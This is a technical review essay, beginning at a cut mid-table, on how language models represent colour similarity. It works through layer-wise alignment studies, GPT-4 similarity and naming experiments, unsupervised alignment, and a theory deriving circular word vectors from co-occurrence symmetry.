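| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

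The peaks of 0.20 to 0.26 are not far above what noise could produce with 122 items. Loyola and colleagues report that shuffled and random representations score near zero, which would be expected with thousands of descriptions but is harder to reconcile with the formula with only 122. The larger samples are more reliable, and they show a real match that declines by the last layer. With up to 1,000 descriptions, the peaks were still 0.19 to 0.22, compared with the roughly 0.05 the formula gives for noise, and the last-layer scores were 0.02 to 0.10.

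For four of the five text-only models, the peak was at layer 0 or 1 in all 20 samples, although the abstract places it in "intermediate layers". At layer 0 the network hasn't yet combined any words, so the vector for "dark green" is the average of its tokens' vectors.

This suggests that much of the match could come from shared words. "Dark green" and "bright green" have similar vectors at layer 0 because they share a word, and they have similar colors because both are green. CKA would detect this agreement even if every word had a random vector. The model wouldn't need to represent green as closer to blue than to red, which is the kind of structure Abdou and colleagues tested for by giving each color word a single position.

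The results for basic color terms fit this explanation. Loyola and colleagues infer from the higher scores that such terms evoke standard categories and so preserve perceptual structure. But descriptions without these terms, like "shark skin", also share fewer words with one another, which could explain their lower scores. The scores for Gemma-2-2B come from only 27 descriptions of each kind, while the others come from 2,916 and 1,761. A simple control would assign each word a fixed random vector and recompute CKA. If the score stayed near 0.3, the match would mostly show that people reuse color words for similar colors.

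The choice of vector also helps explain why the two studies disagree about the first layers. When Loyola and colleagues used the last token instead of the average, Llama's peak moved from layer 0 to layer 3, somewhat closer to the pattern with hex codes. The peaks for Mistral and the smaller Gemma fell below 0.04, while Qwen's rose to 0.23 and stayed at layer 0. Loyola and colleagues consider last-token vectors unreliable for this purpose. Singh and Chopra used last-token vectors, though with a different prompt and different models.

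### Is the geometry linguistic?

Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models' color geometry is partly universal across languages but linguistic rather than perceptual. Their main evidence is that the languages match each other better than any of them matches CIELAB. To compare two languages, they took descriptions of the same colors in both, built a similarity table for each language and compared the tables with CKA. Averaged over language pairs, the text-only models scored 0.60 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. The decline is not always steady, since Gemma-2-9B dropped to 0.13 halfway through the network and then rose to 0.47.

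These scores are not comparable with the CIELAB scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how ordinary CKA moves toward 1 as the number of dimensions outgrows the number of items, even for unrelated data. CIELAB's three dimensions limit this bias in comparisons that include it, but nothing limits it when both sets are language model vectors with thousands of dimensions. Eight of the ten languages have between 164 and 424 descriptions, so the matched sets are probably small, and two unrelated sets of vectors could get a high score. An existing corrected version of CKA would show how much agreement between languages remains without this bias.

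The same bias weakens their explanation for the decline. They found that CKA is higher in layers with a higher *effective rank*, a measure of how many dimensions vary substantially (correlations of about 0.76 to 0.99). They infer that late layers compress information into fewer dimensions and lose fine color distinctions. But the bias in CKA also grows with the number of dimensions in use, so some of this correlation would appear even if the vectors contained nothing about color.

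Showing that the geometry is linguistic would require a linguistic standard to compare it with, such as the table of graded color names that Igali and Shamoi used for image models. A poor match with CIELAB is not enough, because CIELAB is itself an imperfect guide to human similarity judgments. Singh and Chopra compared their models with human judgments and found a good match, but they used hex codes. The evidence supports a weak match between averaged word vectors and CIELAB, but it doesn't settle whether a model's geometry is closer to how people name colors or to how they see them.

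Loyola and colleagues also tested whether the geometry is useful. They trained linear classifiers, which are linear mappings that pick a category, at different layers for six tasks. One task was to separate warm from cool colors, where guessing would be right half the time. Mistral reached 96.7 percent accuracy at layer 6, Llama 95.0 percent at layer 4 and Qwen 90.8 percent at layer 2.

Such accuracy shows that the information is there, but not that it comes from a color geometry. A classifier could do well on descriptions like "dark green" by learning lists of warm and cool words. The classes are also a little odd, because cool colors are those with hue angles from 90 to 270 degrees, which makes pure screen blue, at 306 degrees, neither warm nor cool.

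The layers that do best on the task are not the ones that best match CIELAB. In Loyola and colleagues' tables of mean-pooled scores, alignment peaks at layer 0 for Mistral, Llama and Qwen, although they write that Mistral's accuracy peaks exactly where its alignment does. Their headline correlation between alignment and accuracy, 0.70 for Llama on the user-made names, has a p-value of 0.035, which corresponds to a sample of only about nine layers. It is one of 120 correlations that they calculated for different measures, tasks, models and datasets. Of these, 15 were significant, when chance alone would produce about six. The average size was 0.38. Geometry and accuracy may be related, but these results are too weak to use one as a stand-in for the other.

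### What the decline in late layers means

A model can probably still use its color structure even when that structure doesn't appear in the last layer. In a GPT-type model, the last layer's vector for each token is used only to predict the next token. After a hex code, the next word could well be "is" whatever the color, so the final vector at that position may differ little between red and blue.

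The model can still use the color afterward. At every layer, a token draws on the vectors of earlier tokens from the layer below. A later word can therefore pick up the color at layer 10, where it is still clear, so what happens to the original vector by layer 30 hardly matters. Singh and Chopra's examples fit this explanation. When the models continued the prompt containing #9B081A, the continuations included "dark red" and "maroon", even though the color maps degrade toward the last layers.

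The decline might also come from how researchers measure distance. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five dimensions with extreme values often dominate cosine similarity in the late layers of models such as BERT and GPT-2. In BERT's second-to-last layer, removing one of the 768 dimensions changed the similarities so much that the new ones explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the old. Yet these dimensions were not the most important for the models' predictions. Once all dimensions were on the same scale, the late layers no longer looked worse than earlier ones at matching human judgments of word similarity.

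Both color studies compute cosines from unscaled vectors, so the same effect could be present in their results. It probably doesn't explain all of the decline, because Singh and Chopra used the same method on emotion words and found that the match with human ratings stayed fairly stable in the late layers. Repeating the color analysis with rescaled dimensions would take little effort and would show how much of the decline remains.

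Straight-line distances can also miss structure that lies on a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B represents days and months when answering questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" At layer 28 of 32, the months form a closed loop. The paper compared distances between months in that layer with distances between the model's output probabilities. The two sets had a correlation of 0.89 when measured along the loop, but only 0.53 when distances in the layer were measured in straight lines. If hues also form a loop in late layers, cosine distance could make their structure look weaker than it is.

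### Changing the color inside a model

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its vectors and see whether its answers change. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) did this for color in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers gave the model about 900 hex codes in a sentence that ended with "is for the color", so that the next word would be a color name. At layer 19, the vectors for the last token formed a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension.

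Bhalla and colleagues sorted the vectors by hue, averaged each group and drew a path through the averages. They then moved one prompt's vector along this path in steps, letting the model finish its computation after each step. The probabilities of seven names, from "red" to "purple", changed smoothly as the vector moved. The model therefore still represents hue well past the middle of the network in a form that affects its answer, at least at a position where it is about to name a color.

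This experiment doesn't show that the model normally relies on exactly these vectors, because a shift can apparently produce the right answer without recreating what the model ordinarily does. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), an artificial shift had a strong effect in one Llama model, while an equally large shift in the direction of the model's natural change had almost none.

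Removing color information would be a more direct test. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives a method for doing this with the direction that distinguishes one language from another. If h is a token's vector, μ is the average vector and d is a direction of length 1, the edited vector is

h′ = h − [(h − μ) · d] d

This sets the vector's position along d to the average and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. For color, researchers could take the vector for a color word, remove the few directions that best separate hues, one layer at a time, and then ask the model whether that color is closer to orange or to blue. They would need to repeat the test with random directions to rule out the possibility that any change of this size makes the answers worse. If removal hurts at layer 8 but not at layer 25, the model has already used the color by layer 25, and the late decline in CKA does no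 harm. If removal also hurts at layer 25, where CKA is low, the model depends on something that CKA does not capture.

A second test would check whether the hue circle matters or only the separate colors on it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) replaced only the circular part of a model's vectors for days and months. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as well as replacing the whole vector. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved a vector along the loop of weekdays, the most likely answer went through the days in order, but moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbors. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) adds a way to move a vector toward or away from the center of the loop as well as around it. For colors, a path around the hue circle from red to green should pass through orange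 and yellow.

The model's task in these tests should be to compare colors rather than name them. A model could pick the word "orange" from a vector without using the fact that orange is close to red. If moving the vector for "red" a little toward orange made the model judge red more similar to yellow, that would be good evidence that the model uses distances between colors.

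## Asking models to judge and name colors

Researchers can also ask a model about colors, as psychologists ask people. This way, they don't have to choose a layer or vector to analyze, and they can test commercial models whose internal workings are secret. But they see only the answer and have to infer how the model reached it.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, matched people most closely. Using only the distances between colors implied by similarity ratings, an algorithm could match 85 of 93 colors in GPT-4's ratings to the same colors in people's ratings. But GPT-4's training data included images. For GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, the algorithm matched 11.

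### Rating pairs of colors

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of colors were, using the 14 colors from Ekman's 1954 experiment. They converted each color's wavelength to an approximate hex code. The prompt described the task, gave three example pairs with their human ratings, and asked for the similarity of a new pair on a scale from 0 to 1. In the examples, two oranges (#ff5700 and #ff9b00) were rated 0.76, while red and a light blue were rated 0.02. Each model rated every pair ten times, and the researchers correlated the averages with Ekman's data.

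GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.84, and both older models' ratings correlated above 0.6. (The 2023 preprint gives 0.89 for GPT-4.) When the researchers added nine in-between colors and applied multidimensional scaling to GPT-4's ratings, the colors formed a wheel.

The margin of error around 0.84 is tiny, but it covers only the variation in GPT-4's own answers, not how much the result would change with other colors or other people. Fourteen colors from the spectrum are also an easy set, because they differ mostly in hue.

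Memorization could explain part of the result. Ekman's table has been in print for decades, so it may well be in the training text, although a model that had memorized it would still have to match the hex codes to wavelengths. To test models on data that couldn't have been in their training text, Marjieh and colleagues collected new similarity ratings for musical notes and spoken consonants. GPT-4's correlations with these ratings were 0.92 and 0.57, close to the correlations between two halves of the human raters, 0.95 and 0.63. Since GPT-4 can do this kind of task without having been trained on the answers, memorization is a less likely explanation for the color result, but the test doesn't rule it out.

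The researchers also asked GPT-4 to explain its color ratings. "Brightness" came up in 36 percent of the explanations and "hue" in 35 percent. GPT-4 can discuss colors in the right terms, but a model's explanation of a rating may have little to do with how it produced that rating.

### Naming the Munsell chips

In a second experiment, Marjieh and colleagues converted the 330 Munsell chips to hex codes and had the models choose the best of 15 color names for each. They gave the same task to 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers, who saw the colors on a screen. For each chip, they kept the name that each group or model chose most often.

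They compared the results using the *adjusted Rand index*, which ignores the names themselves and looks only at how they group the chips. For every pair of chips, it checks whether the two sets of names agree on putting the chips together or keeping them apart. Suppose one speaker calls two chips green and two blue, while another calls three of the four green and only the last one blue. They agree on three of the six pairs, but random groups of these sizes would agree just as often. The index corrects for this:

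adjusted index = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0

Identical groupings score 1. In English, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against the human names, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 and GPT-3 scored 0.39. The names from Lindsey and Brown's speakers scored 0.73 to 0.75, so GPT-4's naming is noticeably further from the average English speaker's than that of another group of English speakers. Its most obvious error is overusing "turquoise", which was its main choice for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people.

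Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). Asked in Russian, GPT-4 also made this split, but it used *goluboy* more broadly than people did. It preferred *goluboy* for 33 chips and *siniy* for 18, while Russian speakers preferred *goluboy* for 26 and *siniy* for 29. GPT-3.5 also separated light from dark blue, which is better evidence that a model can learn the distinction from text. However, both words were on the list, so the models had to apply the distinction but did not have to come up with it.

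A model could learn to name colors from web pages that pair hex codes with names, without learning how the colors resemble one another. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced the hex codes with CIELAB coordinates, GPT-4 got worse at naming colors but not at rating their similarity. They concluded that its naming relies heavily on the hex codes in web documents. The similarity ratings are therefore more informative about color structure.

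### How unsupervised alignment works

*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) gave the models a harder test, with 93 colors, which make 4,278 pairs. The human raters were 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red-green color blindness, who rated differences from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same scale and received only hex codes, with no example ratings. The human data come from a 2023 preprint, so they are unlikely to have been in the training text of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 that the researchers used.

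Unsupervised alignment, which Loyola and colleagues also used, has to match the colors from the distances alone, without labels. The algorithm looks for the matching that makes this cost as small as possible:

cost = Σ [D(i, j) − D′(k, l)]² × Γ(i, k) × Γ(j, l)

D(i, j) is the distance between colors i and j for people, and D′(k, l) is the distance between colors k and l for the model. The researchers rescale both sets of distances to run from 0 to 1. Γ(i, k) is the strength of the match between human color i and model color k. If the algorithm matches i with k and j with l, it adds the squared difference between D(i, j) and D′(k, l) to a total. The lowest possible total is the *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* between the two structures.

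Three colors are enough to try this by hand. Suppose people's distances are 0.3 for red and orange, 0.9 for red and blue, and 1.0 for orange and blue. The model's distances for three unlabeled colors are 0.4 for X and Y, 0.8 for Y and Z, and 1.0 for X and Z.

| Red | Orange | Blue | Squared differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | X | Z | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 | 0.02 |
| X | Y | Z | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.06 |
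| Z | X | Y | 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.36 | 0.86 |

The other three arrangements have a mismatch of 0.50 or more, so the best guess is that Y is red, X is orange and Z is blue. (The full formula counts each pair twice and weights every color equally, which doesn't change the order.) Swapping red and orange raises the mismatch by only 0.04 from the best arrangement. A small error in the distances could therefore make the algorithm swap two neighboring colors, but only a large error would make it swap orange and blue.

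With 93 colors there are about 10¹⁴⁴ arrangements, far too many to try. The algorithm starts from a random table of partial matches and improves it step by step. An extra term in the objective keeps the matches spread out at first, which makes the search easier. The search can still get stuck on a mediocre solution, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times with different settings and kept the result with the lowest objective value. They looked at the labels only after choosing that result. A color counts as matched if its strongest partner in the other table is the same color.

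They had already used this method to ask whether one person's red could be another person's green. With language models, it is a strict test of how closely two similarity structures agree.

### Two measures, two different rankings

The table compares each set of distances with the ratings of people with typical color vision.

| Source of the distances | Rank correlation | Colors matched, of 93 | Matching rate |
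|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 | 11.8% |
| RGB values | 0.60 | 5 | 5.4% |
| Guessing | 0 | 1 | 1.1% |

CIELAB's correlation is almost as high as GPT-4's and clearly higher than GPT-3.5's. But GPT-4 has by far the highest matching rate, and CIELAB's is close to chance. CIELAB's low matching rate is surprising because Kawakita and colleagues used the improved CIEDE2000 formula rather than the plain distance.

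The two measures also diverged for people with red-green color blindness. Their ratings correlated at between 0.57 and 0.67 with those of GPT-4 and of people with typical vision, but the algorithm matched only one color between this group and GPT-4, and seven between the two groups of people.

A correlation can be high without any match because most pairs are easy. Imagine that the 93 colors form three families of 31, such as reds, greens and blues. There are then 1,395 pairs within families and 2,883 pairs between them. Suppose two tables agree that colors in the same family are closer than colors in different families, and agree on nothing else. The rank correlation between them is

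3 × (1,395 / 4,278) × (2,883 / 4,278) ≈ 0.66

That is higher than GPT-3.5's correlation with people. But the distances don't distinguish one red from another, or even reds from greens, so the algorithm could do no better than chance. A model could therefore reach a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 on this task with only very coarse knowledge of color.

The matching rate counts a near miss as a complete failure, so GPT-3.5's 11 matches understate how well it captured the overall arrangement of colors. Kawakita and colleagues found that its colors were usually matched with themselves or with similar ones, while CIELAB's matches were scattered.

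The comparison with CIELAB may also be a little unfair. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances, but alignment also depends on their size. People and GPT models both answered on a scale that stops at 7, so they had to give many large differences similar ratings, while CIELAB distances have no such limit. Two sets of distances could rank every pair identically and still be hard to align if one compresses the large distances. A fairer baseline would compress the larger CIELAB distances to fit a scale from 0 to 7 before aligning them. The shared scale can't explain all of GPT-4's success, though, since GPT-3.5 used it too and matched only 11 colors.

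Correlations can also make two structures look less alike than they are. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had models that accept images rate photographs of rocks. They point out that the correlation between a model's ratings and a person's could be low even if both use the same dimensions, such as lightness and texture, but weight them differently. Ideally, a study of color would report the correlation, the matching rate and the agreement on separate dimensions such as lightness and hue.

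### Is the model just doing arithmetic?

A model that receives hex codes could judge how similar two colors are by subtracting their numbers, which requires no knowledge of color. For example, #ff5700 and #ff9b00 are close together because their red and blue values are identical and their green values differ by 68 out of 255.

GPT-4 can't be only reporting RGB distances, because its ratings would then match people's no better than RGB distances do, and the algorithm would pair up 5 colors instead of 85. The same argument applies to plain CIELAB distances, but it is weaker against the possibility that the model calculates a CIELAB-like distance and then compresses the large values to fit the scale. Kawakita and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings are closer to both color spaces than GPT-3.5's are. Better arithmetic could explain this, but so could better knowledge of human perception, because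 the color spaces partly reflect perception.

In a more direct test, Marjieh and colleagues replaced the numbers for Ekman's 14 colors with names from a website, such as "azure", "amber" or "bitter lime". Two of the colors got the same name, "red". The correlation between GPT-4's judgments and people's fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.79. GPT-4 could in principle have recalled a hex code for each name and used the codes to calculate similarity, but it would then have learned those codes in training rather than read them in the question.

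The researchers also replaced the colors with words that people associate with them. Seventeen participants looked at the 14 colors, suggested descriptions and rated one another's suggestions. GPT-4 then compared the lists of descriptions without the codes or names, and its judgments had a correlation of 0.53 with the human similarity ratings. This test isolates GPT-4's own knowledge of color less well than the one with names, because the participants could see the colors and their descriptions already contained information about how the colors look. GPT-4 had to judge which descriptions belong to similar colors.

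Given the results with names, arithmetic is unlikely to explain most of GPT-4's agreement with people, at least for the 14 colors. The same may not hold for the 93 colors, where fine distinctions matter more and many colors have no common name. GPT-4 may be able to tell those colors apart only by their hex codes.

### Did images make the difference?

GPT-4 was trained on both text and images, so its success may not show what a model can learn from text alone. Marjieh and colleagues doubt that the images mattered much. If they had, GPT-4 should have improved on the older models mainly in color. Its correlation was 0.15 higher than the other models' average for color, but it was also 0.16 higher for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants. Images help little with the last three, so the researchers attribute the gains to richer training on text.

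This argument is reasonable, but similar gains can have different causes. Better text training might explain the improvement in pitch, while images explain some of the improvement in color. Equal gains are also hard to compare when the models start from different levels, since a rise from 0.7 to 0.85 closes half the gap to 1 and a rise from 0.4 to 0.55 closes only a quarter.

In both studies, GPT-4 did slightly worse when it was shown the colors than when it was given their codes. Marjieh and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.77 when GPT-4 was shown images, although they gave it no examples in that condition and recorded only one answer per pair. Kawakita and colleagues found a slightly lower matching rate with images. GPT-4 evidently doesn't need to see a color to rate it well, but these results are weak evidence about whether the images in its training data helped.

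Evidence on the other side comes from Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven scales cover general features, such as how pleasant or concrete something is. Six measure how much people experience it through a sense such as sight or smell, and five measure how much they experience it through actions of a body part such as the hands. GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images.

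Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agree with one another. The models reached this standard in 16 of 28 cases for the general scales, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes with senses and actions. The text-only models had none, but neither did Gemini, which was trained on images. This suggests that training on images is not enough.

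They then compared GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 on each scale with how closely that scale relates to vision. The relation to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in improvement, which they take as a sign that images were a major factor. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26 percent.

The 70 percent figure is weaker evidence for an effect of images than it seems, because it rests on 18 scales and on two models that differ in much more than images. In the same study, Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individual people. By that measure, the gap between model and human shrank most for taste, from 2.79 standardized units in GPT-3.5 to 0.05 in GPT-4. Photographs can't show how things taste, so something other than images must have produced much of that improvement.

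*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two factors by comparing models of similar size. GPT-4o handles sound and video as well as text and images, but its ratings of 3,611 words were no closer to human sensory judgments than GPT-4's. Adding more kinds of input therefore doesn't automatically help, though the comparison can't show how well GPT-4 would have matched human judgments without images.

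None of these word ratings measure color similarity. On the vision scale, people rate how much they experience "flower" by seeing, and a model could predict this rating poorly but still represent pink as close to red. Color may also be easier to learn from text than most other sensory knowledge. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, contrast the weak results for the senses with other research in which language models reproduced people's associations between colors and adjectives.

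Training on images doesn't guarantee a humanlike color structure either. Sanders and colleagues compared the dimensions behind each model's ratings of rocks with those behind people's. On the red-green dimension, a standard image classifier had a correlation of 0.01 with people, and even GPT-4o reached only 0.32, compared with 0.93 for lightness. When they allowed GPT-4o two extra dimensions, its red-green correlation rose to 0.80, so the information was present, but in a less tidy form. Igali and Shamoi describe a comparison of 16 networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, who used the same alignment method as Kawakita and colleagues. CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, came closest to human color judgments, and the captions may have helped as well as the images.

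### What text-only models could do

The older models provide the clearest evidence about text, but that evidence is much less impressive. GPT-3.5's judgments correlate with people's at 0.62, barely higher than the 0.60 for subtracting RGB values. It matched 11 colors and most of its misses were close, which suggests that its answers reflect more than RGB distances, but the difference between 11 matches and 5 is small.

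In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether GPT-3, which also learned only from text, could learn what some color names refer to and work out the rest. The prompt paired 63 names with their RGB values, for example "red" with (255, 0, 0). Six were primary and secondary colors, and the other 57 came from a single region of color space, such as the shades around red. The model then had to name colors from elsewhere in the space, such as navy blue.

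GPT-3's first answer was correct 23 percent of the time, and one of its top three answers was correct 34 percent of the time. (The paper's text also mentions a first-answer score of over 40 percent, but its table gives 23.) Four smaller models got between 6 and 11 percent with their first answers.

GPT-3's training data probably included many tables of RGB values, so Patel and Pavlick added a control for memorization. They rotated the color space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees before writing the prompt. "Red" then had the wrong numbers, but its distances to all other colors stayed the same. GPT-3 did about as well as before, with 21 percent accuracy for its first answer and 36 percent for its top three. When Patel and Pavlick instead assigned the names to colors at random, which doesn't preserve the distances, the scores dropped to 11 and 13 percent.

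*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical discussion of the experiment, takes this to mean that GPT-3 had learned the structure of color space and used it to locate new colors. The model may instead have copied names from the prompt. The scoring is lenient enough to count "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red", so a model could find the example with the closest numbers, say pure blue, and answer "blue" when the right answer is "navy blue". This method requires some skill with numbers but no knowledge of color. It would work just as well after a rotation and would fail when the names are random.

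Copying probably isn't the whole explanation. Patel and Pavlick also scored the answers by exact match and found the same pattern, with lower scores. An exact match is hard to get by copying, because the tested names weren't among the examples. To find out how much of the main score reflects knowledge of color, researchers could compare GPT-3 with a simple program that always returns the name of the nearest example.

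It would be more informative to repeat the 93-color test with a larger text-only model, using color names as well as hex codes and adjusting the CIELAB distances to the rating scale. Llama-3.1-8B was trained only on text, but it is small, so a poor result might only mean that it is bad at following the rating instructions. A good result would show that the fine structure GPT-4 reproduces can be learned from text alone.

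## How word statistics can carry the shape of color space

The simplest explanation for color structure in text-only models is that it is already present in how often words occur near one another. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that one regularity in these counts is enough to put word vectors on a circle. They tested the theory on months, years and places, but not on colors. It is a plausible explanation for hues, but still needs a direct test.

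### From word counts to vectors

The theory starts from a table with a row and a column for every word. Let P(i, j) be how often words i and j occur near each other, as a share of all nearby pairs, and let P(i) and P(j) be the shares of the two words on their own. The entry for i and j is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

P(i)P(j) is how often the two words would occur together by chance. The entry is 0 if they occur together that often, 1 if they occur together three times as often, and −2 if they never do. For moderate values, M is nearly the same as pointwise mutual information, which Huh and colleagues used to build a color map from pixels. At twice the chance rate, M is 0.67 and pointwise mutual information is 0.69.

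Word2vec, an influential 2013 method, gives each word one fixed vector by training on nearby words. In earlier work, Karkada and colleagues showed that these vectors approximately reproduce this table. Multiplying two words' vectors number by number and adding the products gives a value close to M for that pair. But a table for 25,000 words contains far more information than vectors of a few hundred numbers can hold, so training keeps only the table's strongest patterns.

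A pattern here is an eigenvector, which assigns one number to every word. To check whether a set of numbers is an eigenvector, take a word's row in the table, multiply each entry by the number of the corresponding word, and add up the results. If this gives the word's own number times some constant, and the constant is the same for every word, the set is an eigenvector. The constant is its eigenvalue, and patterns with large eigenvalues account for more of the table. Each pattern supplies one coordinate of the word vectors:

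coordinate of word i = (i's number in the pattern) × √|eigenvalue|

The numbers in each pattern are first scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

### Six colors on a ring

A small invented table shows how a circle arises from word statistics. Six color words are arranged in a ring. Each has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbors, 0.1 with words two steps away and 0 with the word opposite.

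| | Red | Orange | Yellow | Green | Blue | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Orange | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Yellow | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Blue | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Purple | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

An association of 0.5 means that "red" and "orange" occur together about 1.7 times as often as chance would predict, and 0.1 means about 1.1 times as often. Every row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, because the entries depend only on how far apart two words are on the ring. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*. (Turning the ring by one place leaves the table unchanged, which raises the philosophical problem of whether similarities alone can fix which color is which.)

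The patterns of such a table are always waves around the ring. The flattest wave gives every word the same number. Each row adds up to 2.2, so that is its eigenvalue. The next wave is a cosine, which rises and falls once on the way around. It gives red 1, orange 0.5, yellow −0.5, green −1, blue −0.5 and purple 0.5. For red, the check comes out as

1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 − 0 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.4

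For orange, the same sum gives 0.7, which is 1.4 times orange's value of 0.5, so the eigenvalue is 1.4. A sine wave, which is the same wave shifted along the ring, has the same eigenvalue. Two waves that go around the ring twice each have an eigenvalue of 0.4, and a pattern that alternates between 1 and −1 has an eigenvalue of 0.2.

The flat wave gives all six words the same coordinate, so it carries no information about how they differ. Researchers remove it by centering, which means subtracting the average vector from each word's vector. The leading pair is then the cosine and the sine. If θ is a word's angle on the ring, its first two coordinates are

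√(1.4 / 3) × (cos θ, sin θ)

This is a circle with a radius of about 0.68. Red is at (0.68, 0), orange at (0.34, 0.59), yellow at (−0.34, 0.59) and green at (−0.68, 0), and blue and purple are on the lower half. The circle accounts for 74 percent of what remains after centering (2.8 of 3.8).

Keeping only the leading patterns makes the ring clearer. With all the patterns, red is almost as far from yellow (1.34) as from green (1.41). On the circle, red is 1.18 from yellow and 1.37 from green.

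Karkada and colleagues prove the general version for any number n of words spaced evenly on a ring. Each vector has the form

√(2/n) × [√λ₁ cos θ, √λ₁ sin θ, √λ₂ cos 2θ, √λ₂ sin 2θ, …]

where λ₁ is the eigenvalue of the waves that go around once, λ₂ belongs to those that go around twice, and so on. The proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to hold all of the table's patterns. The later terms bend the circle out of its plane, which explains why months in language models form a loop shaped like a potato chip when researchers plot them in three dimensions.

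The single wave is the strongest only if the association also falls with distance, which translation symmetry does not guarantee. If the association between opposite colors in the table rose from 0 to 0.6, the single wave's eigenvalue would drop to 0.8 and the double wave's would rise to 1.0. The two leading coordinates would then put red and green on the same point. This could matter for real text, because writers often mention contrasting colors together, as with red and green traffic lights. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months, and between years, falls roughly exponentially with the time between them, but they did not measure it for colors.

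### Why the circle survives deletion

If the circle depended only on how often color words occur near one another, a few common phrases such as "red and green" could spoil it. Karkada and colleagues tested this kind of fragility with months. In a table based on English Wikipedia, they set the entry for every pair of months to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then computed vectors of 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The products of their vectors also came close to the original entries, which the researchers had erased. (They left "May" out when drawing the circle because it is also a verb.)

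When a table of word co-occurrences has no entry for a pair of words, other words can supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August", so "December" and "January" have similar rows even when the entry for that pair is empty. With ten strongly seasonal words added to the twelve months, a table of only 22 words was enough to recover the order of the months. Number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not recover it.

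Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Each word i has a favorite time tᵢ and becomes more or less frequent depending on how far t is from it:

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K measures how much the seasons of the two words overlap. The association depends only on the time between tᵢ and tⱼ, so translation symmetry follows from the hidden variable. It also holds for every seasonal word in the vocabulary. As the number of such words grows, the eigenvalues of the leading waves grow in proportion, while the twelve months still account for only 144 entries. Erasing those entries barely changes the leading patterns. The compression to 1,000 dimensions is essential, because vectors with room for the whole table would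 reproduce the erased entries as zeros.

The six-color ring shows the same effect. We can add one object for each hue, say "tomato", "carrot", "lemon", "grass", "sky" and "plum". We give the objects the same associations as before with the colors and with one another, so "tomato" has an association of 1 with "red" and 0.5 with "orange" and "carrot". We then set every entry between two color words to 0, including each color word's entry with itself. The single-wave pair now has an eigenvalue of about 2.3, and the color words still lie on a circle in the right order, though its radius shrinks from 0.68 to 0.46.

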